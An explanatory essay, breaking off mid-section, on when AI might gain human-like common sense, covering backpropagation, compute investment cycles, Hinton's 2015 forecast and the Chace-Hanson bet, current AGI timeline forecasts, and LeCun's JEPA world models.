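# When AI might have human-like common sense, and how investment cycles affect the forecasts

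## Common sense, backpropagation and investment cycles explained

In artificial intelligence (AI), common sense means everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences, good enough to predict what will happen when someone acts. Computer scientists have wanted to give it to machines since the 1950s. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, predicted that computers would have it within a decade. Whether this or any later forecast proves right depends partly on what counts as common sense. It also depends on how machines learn, which at present nearly always involves a procedure called backpropagation, and on how long companies keep paying for the hardware this requires.

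### What common sense covers

The writer Calum Chace describes common sense as a mental model of the world that lets us predict what will happen, though he doubts that anyone can define it precisely. He retells an example from Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, in which someone on a stage throws a chair into the audience. Any adult can predict that people will raise their arms to shield themselves, that the chair will probably do some damage, and that people will be quite upset. A machine without common sense could hardly begin to make these predictions.

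The prediction depends partly on plain facts, such as that chairs are hard and that audiences sit close together. People seldom write such facts down because nobody needs to be told them. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016), in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, gives the examples that stoves are hot and that people don't usually own twelve toasters. The second fact is why an advertising system looks stupid when it offers a toaster to someone who has just bought one.

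Knowing where the chair will go takes intuitive physics. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written at the US defence research agency DARPA, summarises what psychologists have learned about this from infants. Babies expect an object to hold together, to travel along a continuous path and to move only when something touches it, and they show surprise when a staged scene breaks one of these rules. Making sense of the raised arms and the anger afterwards takes an understanding of other people, which Gunning calls intuitive psychology. Most everyday questions mix these kinds of knowledge. For example, to say whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, a person needs to know how big elephants are and to form a rough mental picture of the attempt.

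Common sense also includes the ability to act on all this, for example by ducking. A system might describe the flying chair perfectly and still steer a robot into its path. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues look for understanding in behaviour. They say that an animal treats an unfamiliar thing as an object when it immediately pushes it, picks it up or looks behind it. They describe an experiment in which rooks could get food out of a transparent tube only by moving a stick in the right direction. Moving it the wrong way dropped the food into a trap. Once the birds had learned the task, the experimenters gave them tubes with the same working parts in a different arrangement, and some rooks solved these within a few trials. The experimenters took this as evidence that those birds understood the cause and effect involved, because a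 memorised association would have failed. Lucy Cheke, a co-author, finds that ordinary jobs depend on the same basic skills, such as remembering where things are and working out what a colleague's ambiguous behaviour means.

The aim of giving programs common sense goes back to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which he had presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. McCarthy and Minsky later described the paper's central program, the "advice taker", as a system that people could instruct in declarative sentences as well as commands. By McCarthy's test, a program had common sense if it could work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knew and what people told it.

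That test is about understanding sentences, and so are most later ones. Shanahan and colleagues think tests should start earlier, with the knowledge that language depends on. To understand "the falling rock smashed the bottle", they point out, one must already know what an object is, what motion is and how one event causes another, and many animals know something of all this without any language. They also note that the field has no agreed definition of common sense. Bauer, in *AI with common sense*, counts eight concepts behind the phrase, with roots in Aristotle, the Scottish Enlightenment and Vico. So two people can disagree about whether a machine has common sense because one is thinking of how it answers questions and the other of how it acts in a kitchen.

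Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires much more than common sense. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics and long-term memory. Commonsense knowledge, tested with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, makes up 2% of the total score. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored the full 2% for commonsense knowledge and 27% overall.

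Their 2% covers less than the common sense in the chair example. Hendrycks and colleagues put understanding other minds under reasoning and leave out physical skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a similar division. It lists commonsense knowledge, including intuitive physics, under memory, and puts social cognition and control of a body elsewhere. Common sense in the broad sense therefore spans several of these categories, but it doesn't require calculus or knowledge of the Congress of Vienna. At best, a forecast date for AGI is the latest date by which AI would have common sense. If the forecaster's definition of AGI excludes physical skills, common sense could arrive later.

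### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network learns by changing its weights, and a procedure for changing them is called a learning rule. In the standard learning rule, backpropagation works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

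Two weights are enough to show it. Let the input be 2, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 3, and let the right answer, the target, be 4. The forward pass multiplies through:

- middle value: 2 × 0.5 = 1
- output: 1 × 3 = 3
- loss (the measure of error): ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is 3 − 4 = −1. This means that raising the output slightly would lower the loss by about the same amount. The output is the middle value times the second weight, so the gradient for the second weight is −1 × 1 = −1, and the gradient for the middle value is −1 × 3 = −3. The middle value is the input times the first weight, so the gradient for the first weight is −3 × 2 = −6. This gradient is larger in size because any change to the first weight is multiplied by both the input, 2, and the second weight, 3.

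Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight becomes 0.56 and the second 3.01. The output is then 2 × 0.56 × 3.01, or about 3.37, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. Training a large model repeats this over a huge number of examples.

A cruder method gets the same gradients by changing one weight at a time and running the network again. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501, for example, lowers the loss by 0.00598, almost 6 times the change in the weight. But this takes an extra run for every weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of them. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass.

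The method has two requirements that matter to anyone who wants to replace it. The first is that the computer must keep the intermediate values from the forward pass. In the example, the gradient for the second weight used the middle value, 1, so the computer had to store that number until the backward sweep. In a real network, each layer also applies a curved function, σ, to its inputs. *TokenSeek* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each layer then contributes a factor σ′(a)W on the way back, where W is the layer's weights, a is the value that went into σ, and σ′(a) is the slope of σ at that value. The gradient for the first layer contains the product of these factors for all the layers above it, and the computer needs each layer's stored a to calculate the slopes.

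These stored values, known as activations, take up a lot of memory. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), training memory holds the weights, their gradients, the running averages that the optimiser keeps, and the activations. When a system processes many examples at once, the activations can fill nearly all of this memory. Zeng and colleagues put their share at 87% when further training Llama3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. As Ahmed and Oyallon explain in *Know What You Need* (2026), engineers can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this requires more calculation.

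The other requirement is exact derivatives. To calculate them, the computer needs an exact description of the function each layer computes, and that function must have a usable slope. A unit that only switches between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no error signal gets past it. If a chip's behaviour differs from its written description, the calculated derivatives are for a different network from the one running. Small errors also accumulate as the sweep goes back through the layers, which Ahmed and Oyallon give as a weakness of conventional approximations. Their method recomputes only the most important parts of a layer and can still give gradients that are right on average and close to the exact ones. In practice, then, the derivatives can be slightly inexact, though there is little room for error in a network with many layers.

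### From money to trained systems

Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), it took another 26 years for computing power to grow enough to make the method effective. Researchers had mostly lacked compute, the amount of calculation available to train, test or run a system, and compute costs money.

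The money goes first into chips and the buildings that house them. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a figure of $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but this is per gigawatt of power for the servers alone, not for the whole data centre.

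Spending turns into compute only after a delay. Based on permits and building progress, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be fully operational by September 2027 and the first phase of Meta's Hyperion to open in January 2028. Suppliers can also cause delays, so a fall in spending does not always reflect a loss of confidence. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

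Many developers of leading models rent much of their compute. OpenAI gets its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

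The last link runs from compute to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model it with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. In the second equation, A improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, while a positive β makes further improvement harder as the easy ideas run out. Money therefore helps in two ways, by paying for bigger training runs and for the experiments that make each run more effective. The model assumes that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits the search for new ideas, which its authors admit is open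 to dispute. It also concerns software work, and a tight link between compute and programming would not establish an equally tight link between compute and common sense, such as knowing what a thrown chair does.

A funding cut can enter this chain at two places, with different delays. If investors stop backing a developer that rents its compute, the developer has to shrink its experiments and its next training run as contracts expire. If the owners of data centres cancel their orders, developers notice little until the cancelled buildings would have opened. In both cases, existing chips will usually stay in use, because a finished data centre costs little to run compared with what it cost to build. Models that are already trained also still work. The first effect of a cut is therefore slower growth in compute, and Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring would slow too.

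An investment cycle is a rise in AI spending followed by a fall. Funding and interest fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. The present rise is far larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Growth in compute could slow even if investors stay keen. Epoch AI observes that the leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but once they use a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend on total chip production. Speeding up that production would take dramatic economic changes, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

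### What makes a forecast checkable

The forecast "Machines will soon have common sense" can never be proven wrong. For people to check a forecast, it needs a target, a date, a probability and a way to decide whether it came true.

The hard part is defining what counts as human-like common sense. In 2016, Lemire suggested a concrete test of whether software could pick up an unfamiliar game from Apple's App Store, without instructions, and play it competently within minutes. The software would only need to play as well as a five-year-old, but it would have to cope with many different games without having practised on thousands of them. Anyone could run this test, though it would show little about how well the software understands people.

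A target that mentions human ability also has to specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions. They want the tasks kept private so that the answers don't appear in any system's training data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions of AGI based on human psychological tests highly for being this specific about the comparison group. It also notes that these definitions leave open whether a system passes if it performs only when someone prompts it, so two honest judges could disagree about the result.

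A forecaster who says "probably" can claim some credit whatever happens. Giving a numerical probability makes this harder, although a single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 60%. Testing that requires many 60% forecasts, about six in ten of which should come true. Betting odds also express a probability as a number, since a bet at 50 to 1 breaks even when the chance of winning is about 2%.

Settling the matter requires either a test fixed in advance or a person both sides trust. The two men who bet on Hinton's forecast in 2016 chose a person, so they didn't have to agree on a definition, but nobody else could work out beforehand what would count as a win.

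## The forecast that machines would have common sense within a decade

Hinton made his ten-year forecast in May 2015, while working at Google. In The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), he described a plausible path from the software of the time to a version with close to human reasoning and logic. "Basically, they'll have common sense," he said. He expected people to chat with such computers for fun and perhaps grow attached to them. He thought irony would take longer, and joked that computers would match Americans at it before they matched the British.

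Hinton's forecast was about reasoning and conversation. It didn't include physical skills, such as a robot ducking a flying chair, so it covered only part of common sense, broadly defined.

### Thought vectors

Hinton based the forecast on what he called thought vectors. A network can give each word a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates in a "meaning space", where words with similar uses lie close together. A sentence is then a path from one word's position to the next. The network can condense this path into a single new vector, the thought vector, which should hold the meaning of the sentence without its particular words.

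Google was interested in thought vectors partly for translation. Its software at the time looked up individual words and searched old translations to see how phrases were usually translated, and the results often made no sense. With thought vectors, a network would convert an English sentence into a vector, map it into the French meaning space and turn it into a sequence of French words.

The network learns the coordinates during training. The words start at random positions, so the first translations are gibberish. Training compares the network's translations with human ones and uses the error to adjust each word's position, much as it adjusted the two weights in the earlier example. After enough sentences, the positions reflect how people use the words.

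Hinton's evidence that these positions capture meaning was a sum: take the vector for Paris, subtract France, add Italy, and the result is Rome. A made-up space with only two coordinates shows how this can work:

- France (1, 0) and Paris (1, 3)
- Italy (4, 0) and Rome (4, 3)
- Paris − France + Italy = (1 − 1 + 4, 3 − 0 + 0) = (4, 3)

Subtracting France from Paris leaves (0, 3), which is the step from a country to its capital. Adding the same step to Italy gives Rome. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and the result is usually near Rome rather than exactly on it, so the program picks the closest word. The network learned this relation from the way people write, although nobody told it what a capital is.

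Hinton did not explain in the interview exactly how this would lead to reasoning, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. If a thought is a vector, drawing a conclusion means moving from one vector to another, and a network could learn such steps from examples just as it learns the vectors for words. A network that learns from how people use language might also learn many of the unwritten facts behind common sense without anyone listing them.

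The approach also offered a way to deal with what programmers call the genie problem. Hermann Hauser, a Cambridge computer scientist, told The Guardian that a computer gives people exactly what they wished for, but people are not very good at wishing for the right thing. He thought the important part of understanding speech was "figuring out what the guy wants", and that Hinton and others could be on the way to solving this.

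The sum with Paris and Rome is still far from predicting what an audience will do when someone throws a chair. The sum recovers a fixed relation between pairs of words that appear together in a great many texts. To make the prediction, a system has to combine several facts about a scene that perhaps nobody has described. Hinton knew that many people would deny that a vector can capture a thought, and he replied that "there's no reason why not". That is a fair answer to someone who calls the idea impossible, but it gives no reason to expect success in ten years instead of thirty.

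### The conditions Hinton added in 2020

Five years later, MIT Technology Review asked Hinton why he was so sure that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence. In the interview, which Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* excerpts at length, he said he believed deep learning would be able to do everything, but that it would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". His example was the transformer, a network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It produces very good vectors to represent the meanings of words, and by 2020 almost all the best language software used it.

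Hinton most wanted breakthroughs in "how you get big vectors of neural activity to implement things like reason". His 2015 forecast depended on that same step. Halfway through the decade, researchers had much better vectors, but by his account they still had to work out how to get reasoning from them.

He also called for a massive increase in scale, meaning both bigger networks and more data. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of the day, had 175 billion weights. Hinton called GPT-3 a thousand times smaller than the brain, though the ratio of his two figures is about 570. He did not think size was the only difference, because people are better than neural networks at learning from little data relative to their number of connections.

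When the interviewer suggested that common sense was the next big capability to tackle, Hinton agreed that it was one of the very important ones and added motor control. He thought GPT-3 must understand a lot to write as it did, though it was unclear how much. He was more impressed by recent work at Google that combined language with fine movement. If a system opens a drawer, takes out a block and reports doing so, he said, it is hard to argue that it doesn't understand what it is doing. His best example of understanding now included physical action, whereas in 2015 he had talked only about language and logic.

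One Slashdot reader complained that the forecast was empty because it amounted to predicting that deep learning will do everything once someone makes the breakthroughs that let it do everything. The complaint is fair about the timing, since nobody can tell in advance how long "quite a few" breakthroughs will take. But Hinton also expected the answer to come from networks that learn vectors, and a return to hand-written rules would have proved him wrong.

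### The bet between Chace and Hanson

In July 2016 Chace and the economist Robin Hanson were reviewing each other's books. Chace's book, *The Economic Singularity*, cited Hinton's forecast. Hanson considered claims of rapid progress in AI grossly overstated and thought the forecast had no chance of coming true, and the two men agreed to a bet. Hanson would pay Chace $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay Hanson $100 if they did not. The deadline was fourteen months after the end of Hinton's decade in May 2025.

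They let David Wood, the chair of the London Futurists group, judge whether machines had common sense, instead of defining it themselves. Chace added that common sense falls far short of consciousness or AGI, so Wood had no reason to require either.

At these odds, Chace could take Hinton's side without thinking Hinton was probably right. Let p be the probability that Chace wins. He gains $5,000 with probability p and loses $100 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even on average when

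5,000 × p = 100 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 100/5,100, or about 2%. Someone who gave Hinton only a 10% chance would expect to make 0.10 × $5,000 − 0.90 × $100 = $410 on Chace's side of the bet. For Hanson the bet made sense only if he put the probability below 2%. The stakes are therefore much better evidence of Hanson's confidence than of Chace's.

p is the probability that Wood decides in Chace's favour, which may differ from the probability that machines will have common sense. Suppose a bettor is certain that they won't have it, but thinks there is a 5% chance that an impressive chatbot will persuade Wood that they do. Chace's side is still worth $155 on average to this bettor. Because the odds are so long and the bet doesn't define common sense, even a small chance of a generous ruling can matter more than the bettor's beliefs about AI.

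Lemire also preferred Chace's side at 50 to 1, even though he thought nobody knew how to give machines common sense. His main reason was that the market for such machines would be enormous, since driving a car, cleaning a house and serving burgers all require some common sense. He had also learned from deep learning that a program can be effective even if its engineers don't understand how it works, and that enough data, computing power and trial and error might produce a solution no one had planned. He thought it was risky to bet against ten years of technological progress. There was no iPhone in 2006, and by 2016 the iPhone was more powerful than a 2006 PC.

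The bet's deadline passed in July 2026. Wood does not appear to have published a verdict, and neither Chace nor Hanson seems to have announced who paid whom. For now, the bet is evidence of what two well-informed people believed in 2016, but it doesn't show whether Hinton was right.

### Current forecasts of automated AI research

Most short-timeline forecasts today are about something other than common sense. Hinton now talks mainly about machines that are cleverer than people. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has put the chance that AI will surpass human intelligence within 20 years at 50%. He used to think this was further off, but changed his mind partly because he came to suspect that backpropagation might be a better learning rule than the brain's.

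Hinton thinks language models already understand. He gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with blue, white and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms white and leaving the yellow ones to fade. This takes a little everyday reasoning about paint and time, which is close to what he predicted in 2015, but it is only one puzzle, and GPT-4 had to deal with it only in words.

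The most detailed of the new forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI and take it to mean that AI could automate all white-collar work.

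Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to get this number is to treat speed-ups as multiplying together, so that 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

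They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
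| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point gained on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but not independent. Two of the methods use people's reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. Much of the rest depends on one organisation's estimate for one company. If METR's figure is too high, the February date especially moves later. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, it predicted slower progress, because this meant AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the runs.

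The group's dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August and around 2030 in November, although the milestone isn't always the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier, but one new piece of evidence moved them sharply in November. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but such a large change within three months suggests that the dates could move again.

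The August update was mostly about a still narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder". The leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when this would happen, but even though the milestone concerns only programming, nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough.

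### Superhuman AI and surveys of experts

Other early dates are for superhuman AI. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had entered a forecasting survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

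Larger panels of experts expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour would.

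The panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century that a system qualifies as AGI, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the two medians, 0.8 × 0.5, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date in the late 2050s. This is only a rough estimate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Experts might also take some years to agree that a system qualifies, in which case AGI would arrive before the date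 of agreement.

In an older survey, the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning roughly machines that can do human work at least as well as people. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was more than 69 years later. The two questions seem to describe much the same world, so at least some respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. The review also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

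Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and recently the people who gave earlier dates have been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that a reader who took the company heads' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

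For example, the median expert in the institute's own survey expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and with almost eight months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The underestimates were not universal, since the combined forecast in the online survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue.

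This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late for the institute's version of AGI. The panel also answered months before METR's estimate for Anthropic, which was a major reason the AI Futures forecasts changed. But Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and forecasters who underestimated progress over that period might still be right about how long the last and hardest tasks will take.

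### Why a date for automated AI research is not a date for common sense

An automated AI researcher has to propose experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results. This work consists of text and numbers, and a computer can check much of it automatically. The definition doesn't require the system to know that a glass at the edge of a table may fall, or that a colleague who says "fine" may be furious. The company in the definition cares about total research output, so a system with strange gaps in its everyday knowledge could still be the better choice if thousands of copies worked around the clock.

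Common sense could also come before the ability to do AI research. A five-year-old has a good deal of common sense but can't do AI research, and neither can most adults. A forecast of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore sets neither an earliest nor a latest date for common sense, and someone could accept it and still take either side of the bet between Chace and Hanson.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a better guide. To automate all white-collar work, a system would have to deal with vague instructions, upset clients and colleagues who don't say what they mean, which it could hardly do without knowing everyday facts and having some grasp of other people. If such a system arrives before 2028, the part of common sense that Hinton described in 2015 will have arrived by then too. The arrival of the institute's AGI would also mean that this part had arrived, but the experts' date for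 it is decades later. Reaching either target would not clearly show that a machine could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the institute leaves out physical tasks and Lifland and colleagues describe their milestone in terms of white-collar work.

Automated research could still speed up progress towards common sense, but how much it would help depends on what is missing. If what is missing is a conceptual breakthrough of the kind Hinton had in mind in 2020, faster researchers should find it sooner, provided they have enough compute for their experiments. If machines need long experience of handling real objects, even a very fast researcher has to wait for robots to get that experience.

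## The view that common sense needs models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks that machines lack common sense because they have too little experience of the physical world, and that more text won't make up for it. In the late 1980s he developed the convolutional network, a design that phone cameras and driver-assistance systems still use. He later spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left in late 2025 to build systems around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

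In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun treats common sense as a world model that can be used to rule out impossible outcomes. Someone who sees a chair flying towards an audience knows that it won't stop in mid-air or pass through the front row, which leaves only a few things that could happen next.

### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made part of this argument at a conference in Paris in July, when he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A sentence such as "the glass fell off the table" leaves out the path of the glass, the sound it made and where the pieces went, while a child in the room sees and hears all of this. But people who are born blind acquire common sense too, so the amount of visual data can't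 be decisive. They do, however, handle objects and move among them, which a model trained on text does not.

LeCun also argues that the method behind language models doesn't work for sensory data such as video. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, which is practical with perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Nobody can list every possible video frame. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits. Most of these frames are noise, but there are still far too many plausible ones to list. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, says on its website that generative methods "do not work well" on real-world sensor data because much of that data is unpredictable.

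LeCun's favourite example is driving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reports a speech in Seoul in October in which he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in some cities, so the comparison is about how much training a machine needs and how well it drives outside familiar areas. The teenager also starts with sixteen years' experience of moving objects and other people. LeCun's point is that this experience has already built a world model, so the lessons only have to add a little to it. The example is good evidence that machines learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence that present methods can't succeed, because a company with enough money can make up for a lot of inefficiency.

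### How JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative to predicting words or pixels is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that represents something, like the word vectors behind Hinton's forecast. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version on video. One round of training goes like this:

1. The program cuts a short clip into small patches and hides some of them.
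2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible patches into encodings.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes these encodings and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the encodings of the hidden patches.
4. A separate copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, which gives the target encodings.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

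The loss for the hidden patches is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, Δ marks the hidden positions, P is the predictor and Ē is the copy of the encoder. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Nobody has to label the videos, because the hidden patches supply the answers.

A made-up video shows why it matters that the target is an encoding. Suppose each frame consists of two numbers: the position of a ball that moves one step to the right every frame, and the brightness of a leaf that flickers at random between −1 and +1. A model that predicts both numbers can learn to predict the ball's position exactly. But any guess between −1 and +1 for the leaf is wrong by 1 on average, so more training can't bring the average error below 1. An encoder can drop the leaf and keep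 only the ball's position, which the predictor can then forecast perfectly. Assran and colleagues give blades of grass and tree leaves as examples of detail worth ignoring, and the path of a moving object as something worth keeping.

The error can fall to zero even more easily if the encoder outputs the number 7 for every frame, because the predictor then only has to learn to predict 7. The encodings are then useless, because a frame with the ball on the left has the same encoding as a frame with the ball on the right. Researchers call this representation collapse. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) explain that the design allows collapse because the encoder and the predictor learn at the same time.

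V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making the targets change slowly. The weights in the copy of the encoder follow a moving average of the main encoder's weights. If a weight is 0.5 in the copy and 0.6 in the main encoder, and each update covers 1% of the gap, the copy's weight becomes 0.501. Because the error never adjusts the copy directly, training can't reduce the error by pulling the targets towards the predictions. This works well in practice, but an encoder that always outputs 7 would still have no error, and Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeVJEPA* that there is no known analytical guarantee that the method prevents collapse.

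*LeVJEPA*, which has LeCun among its authors, replaces the slow copy with a penalty:

loss = matching error + 0.02 × penalty

To calculate the penalty, the program projects the encodings of many clips onto randomly chosen directions and checks whether the results follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If every encoding is 7, all the results in a given direction are the same, so the penalty is large. A proof, rather than experience, shows that this method prevents collapse, and the program no longer needs a second encoder.

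JEPA changes what the network predicts and how its parts fit together, but it keeps backpropagation. *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* proposes a system in which every module is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate the derivatives backpropagation needs. In V-JEPA 2, the error signal passes back through the predictor and the main encoder but not through the copy of the encoder. In *LeVJEPA*, it passes back through the encodings on both sides of the comparison. LeCun therefore disagrees with the builders of language models about the architecture and the training objective, but they all use the same learning rule, so developers can train a JEPA model on the chips they already own.

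### How JEPA plans

Training on video teaches a model what tends to happen, but a robot also has to predict what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the trained encoder and added a new predictor with about 300 million weights. They trained it on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of how the arm and its gripper moved between frames. The predictor takes the encoding of the current scene and a proposed movement, and forecasts the encoding of the next frame. They call the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

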